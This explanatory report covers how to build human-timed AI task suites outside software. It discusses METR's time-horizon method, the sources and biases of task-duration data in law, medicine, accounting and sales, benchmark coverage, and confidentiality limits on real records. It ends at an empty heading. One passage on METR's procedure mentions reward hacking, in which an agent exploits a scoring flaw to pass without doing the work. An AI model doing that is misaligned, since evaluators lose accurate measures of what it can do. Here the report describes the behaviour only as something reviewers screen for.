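# Building human-timed task suites for professional work outside software engineering

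## What is a human-timed task suite, and what does a time horizon measure?

A human-timed task suite is a fixed collection of work tasks, with their files and grading rules, that both skilled people and AI systems attempt. The people's attempts establish how long each task takes. Researchers can then describe an AI system by the length of task it can complete, whereas standard AI benchmarks give only a percentage of correct answers. A system's time horizon is the human completion time at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a qualified person two hours.

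The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because existing benchmarks were hard to interpret. Many consisted of artificial questions, some chosen because current models failed them. Each new benchmark also saturated faster than the last, meaning that models succeeded on so much of it that it no longer distinguished between them. There was also no common scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), so the paper used the time humans take to complete tasks. GPT-2's 50% horizon was two seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 (2025) was about 110 minutes. The frontier horizon doubled roughly every seven months between the two.

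### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with self-contained tasks, in which the instructions and files contain everything needed and a program can check the result. The original suite had 170 of them, nearly all from three collections: HCAST, a varied set of software tasks taking from one minute to 30 hours; RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each; and 66 single-step tasks lasting seconds. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four file names is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out the rules for converting data from one format to another, then writing the script, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock-trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

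METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each recorded attempt is called a human baseline. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the arithmetic mean is three hours and 20 minutes but the geometric mean is two hours, so one slow worker distorts the figure less. The human times also contain errors, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that these affect individual horizons much more than the doubling time.

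The AI system then attempts the same tasks as an agent, meaning a model plus software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. METR now does six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements. Reviewers check runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Each run is recorded as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human contractors were also aiming for. On RE-Bench, it is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

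What remains is to fit a success-duration curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half.

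The formula is adapted from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Item response theory infers a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it, but METR fixes difficulty in advance as human time, and so assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. In the original data that assumption held up well on average: when Kwa and colleagues regressed success rates on the logarithm of human time, R² was about 0.8. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time goes from two to 30 minutes. Tasks with the same human time also differ widely in how hard they are for models. A suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for their human time will overstate every model's horizon, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single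 model's horizon.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical AI system has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 2 for each tenfold increase in task length. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero at a 50% chance of success, positive above it and negative below. In the formula, h is 120 minutes and β is 2, using base-10 logarithms for task times.

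A 12-minute task is a tenth as long as the two-hour horizon, so the log-odds of success are +2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. A 20-hour task is ten times as long as the horizon, which gives log-odds of −2 and a chance of 12%. The same calculation run backwards gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Because the log-odds change by 2 for each tenfold change in task length, 1.39 corresponds to about 0.69 of a tenfold step, or a factor of 4.9. The 80% horizon is therefore two hours divided by 4.9, or about 24 minutes.

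| Time the task takes a person | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | +2.0 | 88% |
| 24 minutes | +1.4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | +0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 20 hours | −2.0 | 12% |

The invented slope is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that both doubled at about the same pace. But the slope can differ between systems. If the log-odds fell by 4 per tenfold increase in task length, a system with the same two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes. It would be much more reliable on short tasks but would fail almost all 20-hour tasks.

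The time horizon falls quickly as the required success rate rises. In the original example, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could greatly change the result. Hospitals and law firms probably care most about performance at these high success rates, where data are thin.

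An agent's 50% success rate at its time horizon reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, using an agent built on GPT-5 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

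### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work on its own before it goes wrong. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs a system could automate, because the suite samples a few kinds of technical work and leaves out most of what fills a working week, such as dealing with other people or pursuing goals that no program can score. A system with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do every job with an eight-hour day. Kwa and colleagues tried to gauge part of this gap by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messier tasks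 than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance on both improved at similar rates. This suggests that the horizon is shorter for messy work, but gives little evidence that it is growing more slowly.

A time horizon also depends on which people the AI is compared with. METR's contractors are low-context workers who know their field but have never seen the project, like a new hire or a freelancer on the first day. Someone who has spent years with the same code, client or patient can be far quicker. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a task rated at two hours would take an insider between seven and 24 minutes. The sample is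 too small to support firm conclusions, but the direction of the result matters for any profession that relies heavily on knowing the client.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on work assigned by its own staff than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of about nine and 16 minutes on real work. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. The size of the gap is uncertain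 because Naam's OpenAI figure includes an adjustment and real assignments differ from suite tasks in more than context.

Finally, a task's length depends on what counts as one task. METR would count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split among many people working in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. By this definition, checking 5,000 emails for relevance to a lawsuit may take weeks of paid time but still be a one- or two-minute task, repeated, whereas planning the defence in the same lawsuit is much harder to divide.

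### The software suite in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have times measured from contractors, and the rest are estimates. The tasks are also not all independent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 80 families of related tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that the family does not dominate.

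Changing the tasks in the suite changed the estimated time horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but a horizon depends on both the model and the suite, so a quoted horizon is incomplete without the name of the suite.

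METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". When a model passes almost every task, too few failures remain to show at what task length its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate becomes less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

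On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with new evaluations of public models. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. On the new measurements, Faisal reports, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but most of its human times are estimates, and longer tasks are less likely to have been timed with people actually doing them.

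The open-ended additions are the closest METR has come to the problems of professional work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these open-ended tasks to support a trend.

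### Why other professions need their own suites

The logistic formula can use a lawyer's task times as easily as a programmer's, but a time horizon measured on software can't be assumed to hold in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other fields grew exponentially at similar rates but differed in absolute level, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Someone has to measure horizons in law, medicine, accounting and sales directly, and these fields mostly lack the supply of tasks and answers that made the software suites possible.

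Automatic scoring is the largest loss when task suites move beyond software engineering. A program can check repaired code by running it, but it can't check a contract that way, and a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. METR's procedure uses the pass mark both to decide which human attempts count towards a task's length and to decide whether an AI run succeeded. If two senior lawyers disagree about whether a memo is good enough, they therefore disagree about how long the memo takes to write as well as about whether the AI can write it.

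The low-context worker is also a less natural baseline outside software. A contractor can learn an unfamiliar code base by reading its files. A doctor seeing a new patient or a salesperson taking on a new account needs records that the law or a contract may keep private, and some of what the regular doctor or salesperson knows was never written down. In sales, the result also depends on the customer's decision, which the task files can't include.

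The choice of tasks also becomes harder to defend. METR used task collections it already had. After revising them, it acknowledged that it had worked without rigid selection criteria and that the trend had shifted partly because of this. A suite meant to represent accounting needs to establish more carefully which tasks accountants do, how often they do them and how long each one takes.

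## Do existing databases of work say how long professional tasks take?

Public data show fairly well which tasks lawyers and accountants do and roughly how often, but not how long each task takes. The main source is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database of 923 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. OpenAI used it to choose occupations for its GDPval benchmark, and researchers at MIT based a study of AI performance on its task list. Durations have to come from other records, most of which were created for other purposes, such as setting doctors' fees or billing clients.

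### What O*NET contains

O*NET's *Task Statements* and *Task Ratings* files have no column for how long a task takes. The current release of *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to one occupation. (The studies below used slightly earlier counts of about 18,800.) *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations and records each task's relevance to the job, importance and frequency. O*NET classes a task as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5, and classes the rest as "supplemental".

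It would be hard to add a duration to each entry, because most entries have no single duration. O*NET has 22 task statements for lawyers, and one of them is to "prepare, draft, and review legal documents", with wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts as examples. A lawyer might check a standard lease in a morning and spend several weeks on a patent application, but both fall under the same O*NET task.

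A test needs a task instance, one concrete occurrence of the work. For this statement, an instance might be reviewing a particular 12-page office lease for a dentist renting the space, comparing it with the terms the dentist agreed to by email, and returning a marked-up copy with a one-page note on what to negotiate. Someone has to supply the lease and the emails, name the state whose law applies, and decide what a good enough markup contains. Each choice changes the time. If the emails contradict the lease on who pays for repairs, for example, the job may take twice as long. The time also depends on the lawyer's experience, since one who reviews dentists' leases every week will finish far sooner than one who usually handles divorces.

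Some statements, such as "Supervise legal assistants" on the lawyers' list, don't lead to a test task because supervision has no finished product and no obvious end. The frequency ratings also depend on what workers count as one occurrence. A lawyer who spends three afternoons on one contract could reasonably report drafting it once or three times.

### Working backwards from the working day

The most careful attempt to fill in the missing durations dates from August 2026. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, wanted to know what share of working time each O*NET task takes up. They split that share into two parts, how often workers do the task and how long one instance lasts:

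time per day on a task = instances per day × time per instance

O*NET supplies the first part by asking workers to choose from seven frequency bins. The researchers converted "hourly or more" into seven instances a day, "several times daily" into two and "daily" into one. For rarer tasks, they used survey data on hours and weeks worked in each occupation to convert answers such as "more than monthly" into a fraction of an instance per day. They averaged the results over the workers who answered. If four out of ten workers do a task daily, four do it several times daily and two do it hourly, the average is 2.6 instances a day.

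No public dataset supplies the second part, how long each task takes. The researchers first asked a language model for these times, but the answers, multiplied by the frequencies, added up to more hours than people work. Comparing two tasks is easier, so they had the model, GPT-5.2, judge which task in each pair within an occupation takes longer per instance. They discarded pairs that the model called equal or couldn't decide, along with answers to which it gave a probability below 70%. They combined the remaining judgments into one ranking with Copeland's method, a voting rule that orders options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

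The last step converts the ranking into minutes with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of constraints. The unknowns are how long each task takes each time it is done. Multiplied by the tasks' frequencies, these times must add up to seven hours, which is an eight-hour day less an allowance for breaks and work that O*NET leaves out. Each task must also take longer than the one ranked below it, by at least a small fixed margin. Many sets of times can meet these conditions, so the program is set to find the one with the widest gap between the longest and the shortest task, on the assumption that most jobs mix very short tasks with very long ones.

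That choice can matter a good deal. For example, the table shows two solutions for an invented job with three tasks, and both fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

| Task | Instances per day | Solution A: time per instance | Solution B: time per instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a client's email | 6 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Review a contract | 2 | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
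| Draft a brief | 0.25 | 8 hours | 18 hours |

The program would select B, in which a brief takes more than twice as long as in A. Real occupations leave less room for the solution to vary because they have about 20 tasks each, and the required margins between neighbours in the ranking use up much of the day. For 64% of occupations, no solution existed until the researchers dropped at least one ranking constraint, starting with the shortest tasks. When they searched for the most different solutions that still met the constraints, these differed from the published one by an average of 1.5 hours a day in total across an occupation's tasks.

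A small error in daily time can produce a large error in task length. Suppose the method overestimates by half an hour a day the time an accountant spends on a task done once a month, or about 0.05 times per working day. Its estimate for one instance of the task is then ten hours too long. The daily shares are therefore much safer than the task durations for planning a suite.

The researchers also checked their estimated ranking against workers' judgments. They recruited people from five occupations, including lawyers, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 10 or 11 per occupation after comprehension and consistency checks. These workers learned what counts as a single instance of a task, judged pairs of tasks from their own occupation and could correct the resulting order. The researchers measured agreement between the estimated and human rankings with Kendall's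 τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on only half. It ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives, which fell just short of statistical significance, to 0.66 for human resources managers. For lawyers it was 0.58, which means the two rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order. Individual lawyers averaged 0.67 against the lawyers' combined ranking, so the method did somewhat worse than a typical lawyer, but in three of the other occupations it did at least as well as a typical worker.

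This is decent evidence that the ranking is about right, but nobody in the study timed any work. Lawyers can agree that drafting a brief takes longer than answering an email without knowing whether the brief takes 8 hours or 18.

The time shares already change some well-known findings about AI and jobs. Researchers usually call a task "exposed" if AI could at least halve the time it takes, and rank occupations by how many of their tasks are exposed. The best-known ranking method, from Eloundou and colleagues, gives core tasks full weight and supplemental tasks half. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks by time instead, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs. Their replacements included actuaries, credit analysts and judicial law clerks. Exposed tasks make up 39% of a judicial law clerk's job under the old weights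 but an estimated 91% of working time. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks left the list even though their exposed share rose from 76% to 80%, because other occupations rose more.

The same problem would affect a task suite. If designers sampled evenly from O*NET's list for law clerks, they would get many quick administrative tasks and too little of the research and drafting that fill most of the day. Weighting tasks by their share of working time would be better, but there is more than one set of shares to choose from. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses shares based only on workers' answers about relevance and frequency, without estimating how long each instance takes. This avoids relying on a language model's judgment, but it treats a phone call as taking as long as building a financial model. In most occupations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found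 no significant correlation between how often people do a task and its estimated share of their time. Where there was a correlation, it was usually negative, so frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day.

### The minutes behind doctors' fees

Medicine has something much closer to a public table of task times. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays doctors a set fee for each service, based partly on how many minutes the service typically takes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has historically accepted most recommendations from the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC), a group of doctors that the American Medical Association (AMA) convenes.

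The RUC gets its times from surveys in which a specialist society describes a service and a typical patient to practising doctors and asks how long the work takes. Each survey needs at least 30 replies. Between 2005 and 2015, surveys on common operations averaged 58 respondents and a response rate of 21%. Because each time is tied to a described patient, the survey data are closer to task instances than O*NET's are. But the doctors answer from memory, and they know that longer times lead to higher fees.

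Operations are a good test of these survey answers because hospitals record when they start and finish. *Validation of physician survey estimates of surgical time using operating room logs* (2006) compared survey times with logged times for 60 procedures and found that the survey times were 31 minutes longer on average. MedTech Dive describes a later *Health Affairs* study in which the RUC had allowed 23% too much time for knee replacements and 18% too much for hip replacements. Surgeons finished more than 80% of first-time replacements in less than the allotted time.

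*Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons* (Reid, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, compared Medicare's surgery times with two independent records of real operations: a national surgical registry and the times that anaesthetists bill to Medicare. The two records generally agreed, and they suggested that Medicare's times are too long on average. The size of the bias is less clear. In 108 RUC reviews of common operations between 2005 and 2015, the estimates differed from the registry times by an average of 18.5 minutes, or about 20%, but they were too short slightly more often (57 times) than too long (51).

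The surveys have since become politically contentious. For 2026, CMS cut the assumed time and work value of nearly 7,000 services by 2.5%, on the grounds that doctors become more efficient with practice and better technology. Healthcare Dive reports that regulators consider the surveys subjective and think respondents have a financial motive to exaggerate how hard their work is. The AMA replied that CMS had assumed the efficiency gain without measuring it, and cited an analysis of 1.7 million operations in which operating times rose by 3.1% between 2019 and 2023. This is a good argument against the assumption that operations keep getting faster, but it doesn't show that the survey times were right, since operating times can rise and still be shorter than the official figures. CMS (2026) repeated its criticism in the proposed fee schedule for 2027, calling the AMA surveys unreliable and citing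 their low response rates.

An error of 20% would be tolerable for a time horizon. It is about a quarter of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports for METR's newest measurements. It is also small compared with the gap Kwa and colleagues found between the times of contractors and those of people who already knew the code. If doctors estimated other work as well as they estimate surgery, a suite could use their estimates for tasks that are too expensive to time.

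The best-checked times are for surgery, which a language model can't do. An operation has a clear start and end, and several people in the room have reason to note both. Consultations, scan readings and reviews of test results are more like the work in a task suite, but the records of how long they take are less reliable. A feasibility study for MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended new studies to obtain objective times for these services. Without such measurements, there is little reason to assume that a doctor's time estimate for a complicated consultation is as accurate as a surgeon's for a knee operation.

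### Timesheets, tax forms and time diaries

Lawyers who charge by the hour produce far more time data than doctors do. They usually record their work in six-minute units with a short description, and many corporate clients also require a code for each entry. A common American set of codes, the Uniform Task-Based Management System, divides a lawsuit into phases such as discovery and trial, with narrower codes inside each phase and separate codes for activities such as research or drafting. A firm with years of coded entries could calculate how many hours its lawyers typically spend on motions that ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, and how widely those hours vary.

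Turning the entries into task times would still take a lot of work. One motion might appear as 40 entries by four people over two months, and someone would have to group them and decide whether the partner's edits belong to the same task as the junior lawyer's first draft. Lawyers also sometimes record a whole day's work on a case as one entry, such as 6.5 hours for a phone call, some research and half a draft. With this practice, known as block billing, a suite builder couldn't tell how long each task took.

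Billed hours also reflect financial incentives. An hourly fee gives lawyers a reason to err on the high side when recording time, and a six-minute minimum turns a two-minute email into six minutes. A fixed fee or a client's budget gives them a reason to record less, and partners often write off hours they think a client will refuse to pay for. Lawyers who fill in their timesheets at the end of the week are also partly guessing. It is hard to know whether the upward or downward effects are larger without comparing timesheets with an independent record, as RAND did for surgery.

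Even an accurate timesheet would usually record the time of a lawyer who already knows the client, whereas METR's contractors had little context for their tasks. Timesheets are therefore best for showing which instances of a task are typical and how their lengths compare. Anyone building a suite would still have to time outsiders on the chosen tasks.

Most of these records are private, but some become public through court filings. Lawyers in American bankruptcy cases file detailed time records when they ask the court to approve their fees, and lawyers on the winning side of some other cases do so when the loser has to pay their fees. These filings are probably the best public source of legal task times, but they overrepresent bankruptcy and courtroom disputes and contain little of the routine contract work that companies give their own legal departments. Lawyers also write them to persuade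 a judge that the hours were reasonable.

Accounting firms also keep timesheets, but the public figures for tax work come from the government. US agencies have to estimate how much time their paperwork takes the public, and the Internal Revenue Service publishes average hours for its tax forms. For the main individual return, it separates record-keeping and tax planning from filling in and submitting the form. These estimates cover only the taxpayer's time, so when an accountant prepares the return, they include the fee as a cost but leave out the accountant's hours. The figures could help a suite builder choose a mix of simple and complicated returns, but they would be a poor substitute for timing an accountant who does hundreds of returns a year.

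Time-use surveys avoid the financial motives because they ask people to account for a whole day, hour by hour. The American Time Use Survey has done this for more than 20 years, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged its activity categories too coarse to estimate time on individual work tasks. The survey can show that an accountant worked nine hours in a day, but not how much of that time went to one client's return.

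Of the four fields, sales has the poorest data on how long tasks take. Salespeople rarely bill by the hour, so they have no equivalent of a lawyer's timesheet. Phone systems can record the length of a call, but preparing for the call may take longer than making it, and one sale can involve dozens of calls over several months.

### Which professional tasks already have benchmarks?

A suite builder might avoid some of this work by timing people on test tasks that others have already written. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, gives an idea of how many there are. Mercor matched the prompts (individual test tasks) in 29 benchmarks to O*NET's list. It included only benchmarks that ask models to carry out realistic work, rather than answer questions about it, and that the best models had not already saturated. A language model tagged each prompt with every O*NET task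 it seemed to fit, and Mercor compared some of the tags with those of human experts.

An O*NET task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks does. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations. Coverage varies widely across the four fields of interest here.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
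| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Sales | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| All occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% |

The higher figures overstate coverage. The average covered occupation has four to five covered tasks, out of the roughly 20 that O*NET typically lists for a job. Requiring five prompts prevents a single odd match from counting as coverage, but the five can be very similar. Five reviews of commercial leases would cover the lawyers' task statement about legal documents, even if the benchmarks contained no wills or patents. Coverage is also uneven within a field. Mercor found that the benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' tasks most exposed to AI but barely cover the work of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose jobs are similarly exposed.

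Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. This figure relies on the time shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, so it shares their uncertainty. It is probably too high because, as Mercor acknowledges, any benchmark missing from the list of 29 makes coverage look lower than it is. The list leaves out benchmarks that models have already saturated, and Mercor limited the number from each job family so that software wouldn't dominate.

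Mercor has a commercial interest in the result because it supplies AI companies with experts in hundreds of professional fields, so gaps in the map are potential business. It also runs its own benchmarks, called APEX, which are among the 29. That doesn't make the counts wrong. A different choice of benchmarks would probably show the same broad pattern of good coverage in law and finance and poor coverage in healthcare, though the exact percentages might change.

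A field can be well covered even if nobody has measured how long its tasks take people, because a prompt counts towards Mercor's five whether or not a person has ever attempted it. Existing prompts can save a suite builder some of the writing, but qualified people still need to do each task while someone records how long they take.

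## How can tasks be realistic when client and patient records are confidential?

A realistic task needs the files a professional would work from, such as a client's emails, a patient's chart or a company's ledger. These files are usually confidential, and the professionals who know them best are often not free to share them. Test builders can redact real records, use public ones, ask for consent, invent a company or patient, or run the test inside the firm or hospital that holds the records. Two recent Mercor benchmarks rely mostly on invented companies. This avoids most of the legal problems, but nobody seems to have tested whether invented files are as hard to work with as real ones.

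### What the law protects

American lawyers have an especially broad duty of confidentiality. Rule 1.6 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes, bars lawyers from revealing any information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, with a few exceptions. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024) explains the scope of this duty, mainly for email discussion groups. The same principles apply whenever lawyers discuss their work with people outside their firm, which would include a company building AI tests.

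Lawyers' duty of confidentiality covers the client's identity and even public information, so lawyers can't pass on transcripts of open hearings in their own cases. Changing the names isn't enough if a reader could still work out who the client is. A lawyer can usually ask a discussion group for cases on whether police may search a rubbish bin outside a house without a warrant. Describing the exact facts of one search is riskier, and even the general question can be a breach if readers can guess the client. The duty continues after the case ends. Older rules prohibited disclosure only if it would disadvantage the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*.

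Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It keeps confidential communications between clients and their lawyers out of evidence, and a client can lose it by sharing them with an outsider. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read documents in which a fraud defendant had worked out a defence with Anthropic's Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties. Any privileged information the defendant had typed in also lost its protection.

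The ruling matters for test builders because running an AI system on a task usually means sending the files to the company that provides the model. However, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the ruling leaves open how courts would treat non-public tools or other privacy policies. A federal court in Michigan had already reached a different result on a related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, because it regarded AI programs as "tools, not persons".

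Under the American Bar Association's main guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers need informed consent before they put client information into a tool that learns from user input. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, treats the opinion as an extension of earlier guidance on cloud storage, which let lawyers use outside services if they took reasonable care. California's State Bar updated its guidance in May 2026. Lawyers there remain responsible for client confidentiality even when they use increasingly autonomous systems (Dent, 2026, *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*).

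Hospitals, doctors and health insurers have a clearer way to share data, because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, stops restricting a record once it no longer identifies the patient. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recognises two ways to reach that point in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Expert Determination, a statistical expert concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small", as Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* explains. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Both methods leave some risk even when properly applied, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*.

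Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information, or use it for anything other than preparing the return, without consent or a specific exception. *Getting Taxpayers' Consent to Disclose or Use Tax Return Information* (2019) summarizes the law. IRS regulations require that clients be told who will receive the information and which items the preparer will share. The law also protects information that the preparer derives from the return, as The Tax Adviser notes, so an accountant can't assume that removing the client's name makes an old worksheet safe to reuse. For other accounting work, the profession's American code of conduct requires accountants in public practice to get a client's specific consent before disclosing confidential information.

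Salespeople have no comparable professional code, but their employers treat customer lists, prices and discount limits as trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. Many employees also sign non-disclosure agreements, which can cover much more than trade secrets.

The main European rule, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about any identifiable person in any line of work. A salesperson's notes on a named buyer therefore count as personal data, and health records receive extra protection. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so a record with all 18 removed may still be personal data in Europe.

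### The trouble with old work

Work that experts have already done is the obvious source of realistic tasks. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload such work. Two summaries of that report, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* and Hills's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, attribute the details to internal documents that Wired obtained. The companies wanted actual files from past or current jobs, with the original request from a manager or client, and preferred work that had taken hours or days. They told contractors to remove personal and confidential information first, and offered a ChatGPT-based tool to help them do so.

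Legal experts cited in the report warned that this relied heavily on each contractor's judgment about what was confidential, and that scrubbing could miss details embedded in the files. Contractors also often can't give permission to use the files, because the files usually belong to an employer and the confidential information in them belongs to a client.

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality covers what they remember as well as what they wrote down, so it still applies when they rebuild a case from memory instead of copying the file. The American Bar Association allows hypotheticals only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the audience could identify the client or situation. It warns that the risk rises when the facts are unusual, the case is in the news or the audience is a small legal community. Long, difficult tasks probably have unusual facts more often, so the tasks that time-horizon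 suites most need may be the hardest to disguise. An expert working from memory may also leave out the false leads that took up most of the time, because they already know how the case ended.

It is safer to borrow the general shape of a real project and invent the facts. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) took this approach for Mercor's benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work. Experts wrote scenarios inspired by their own projects, then spent five to ten days acting them out as partners, associates and analysts, with one person playing the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and reports they produced became the task files. Of the 33 resulting worlds, 22 contain only fictional organisations and the other 11 involve at least one real company.

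### What is lost with real records

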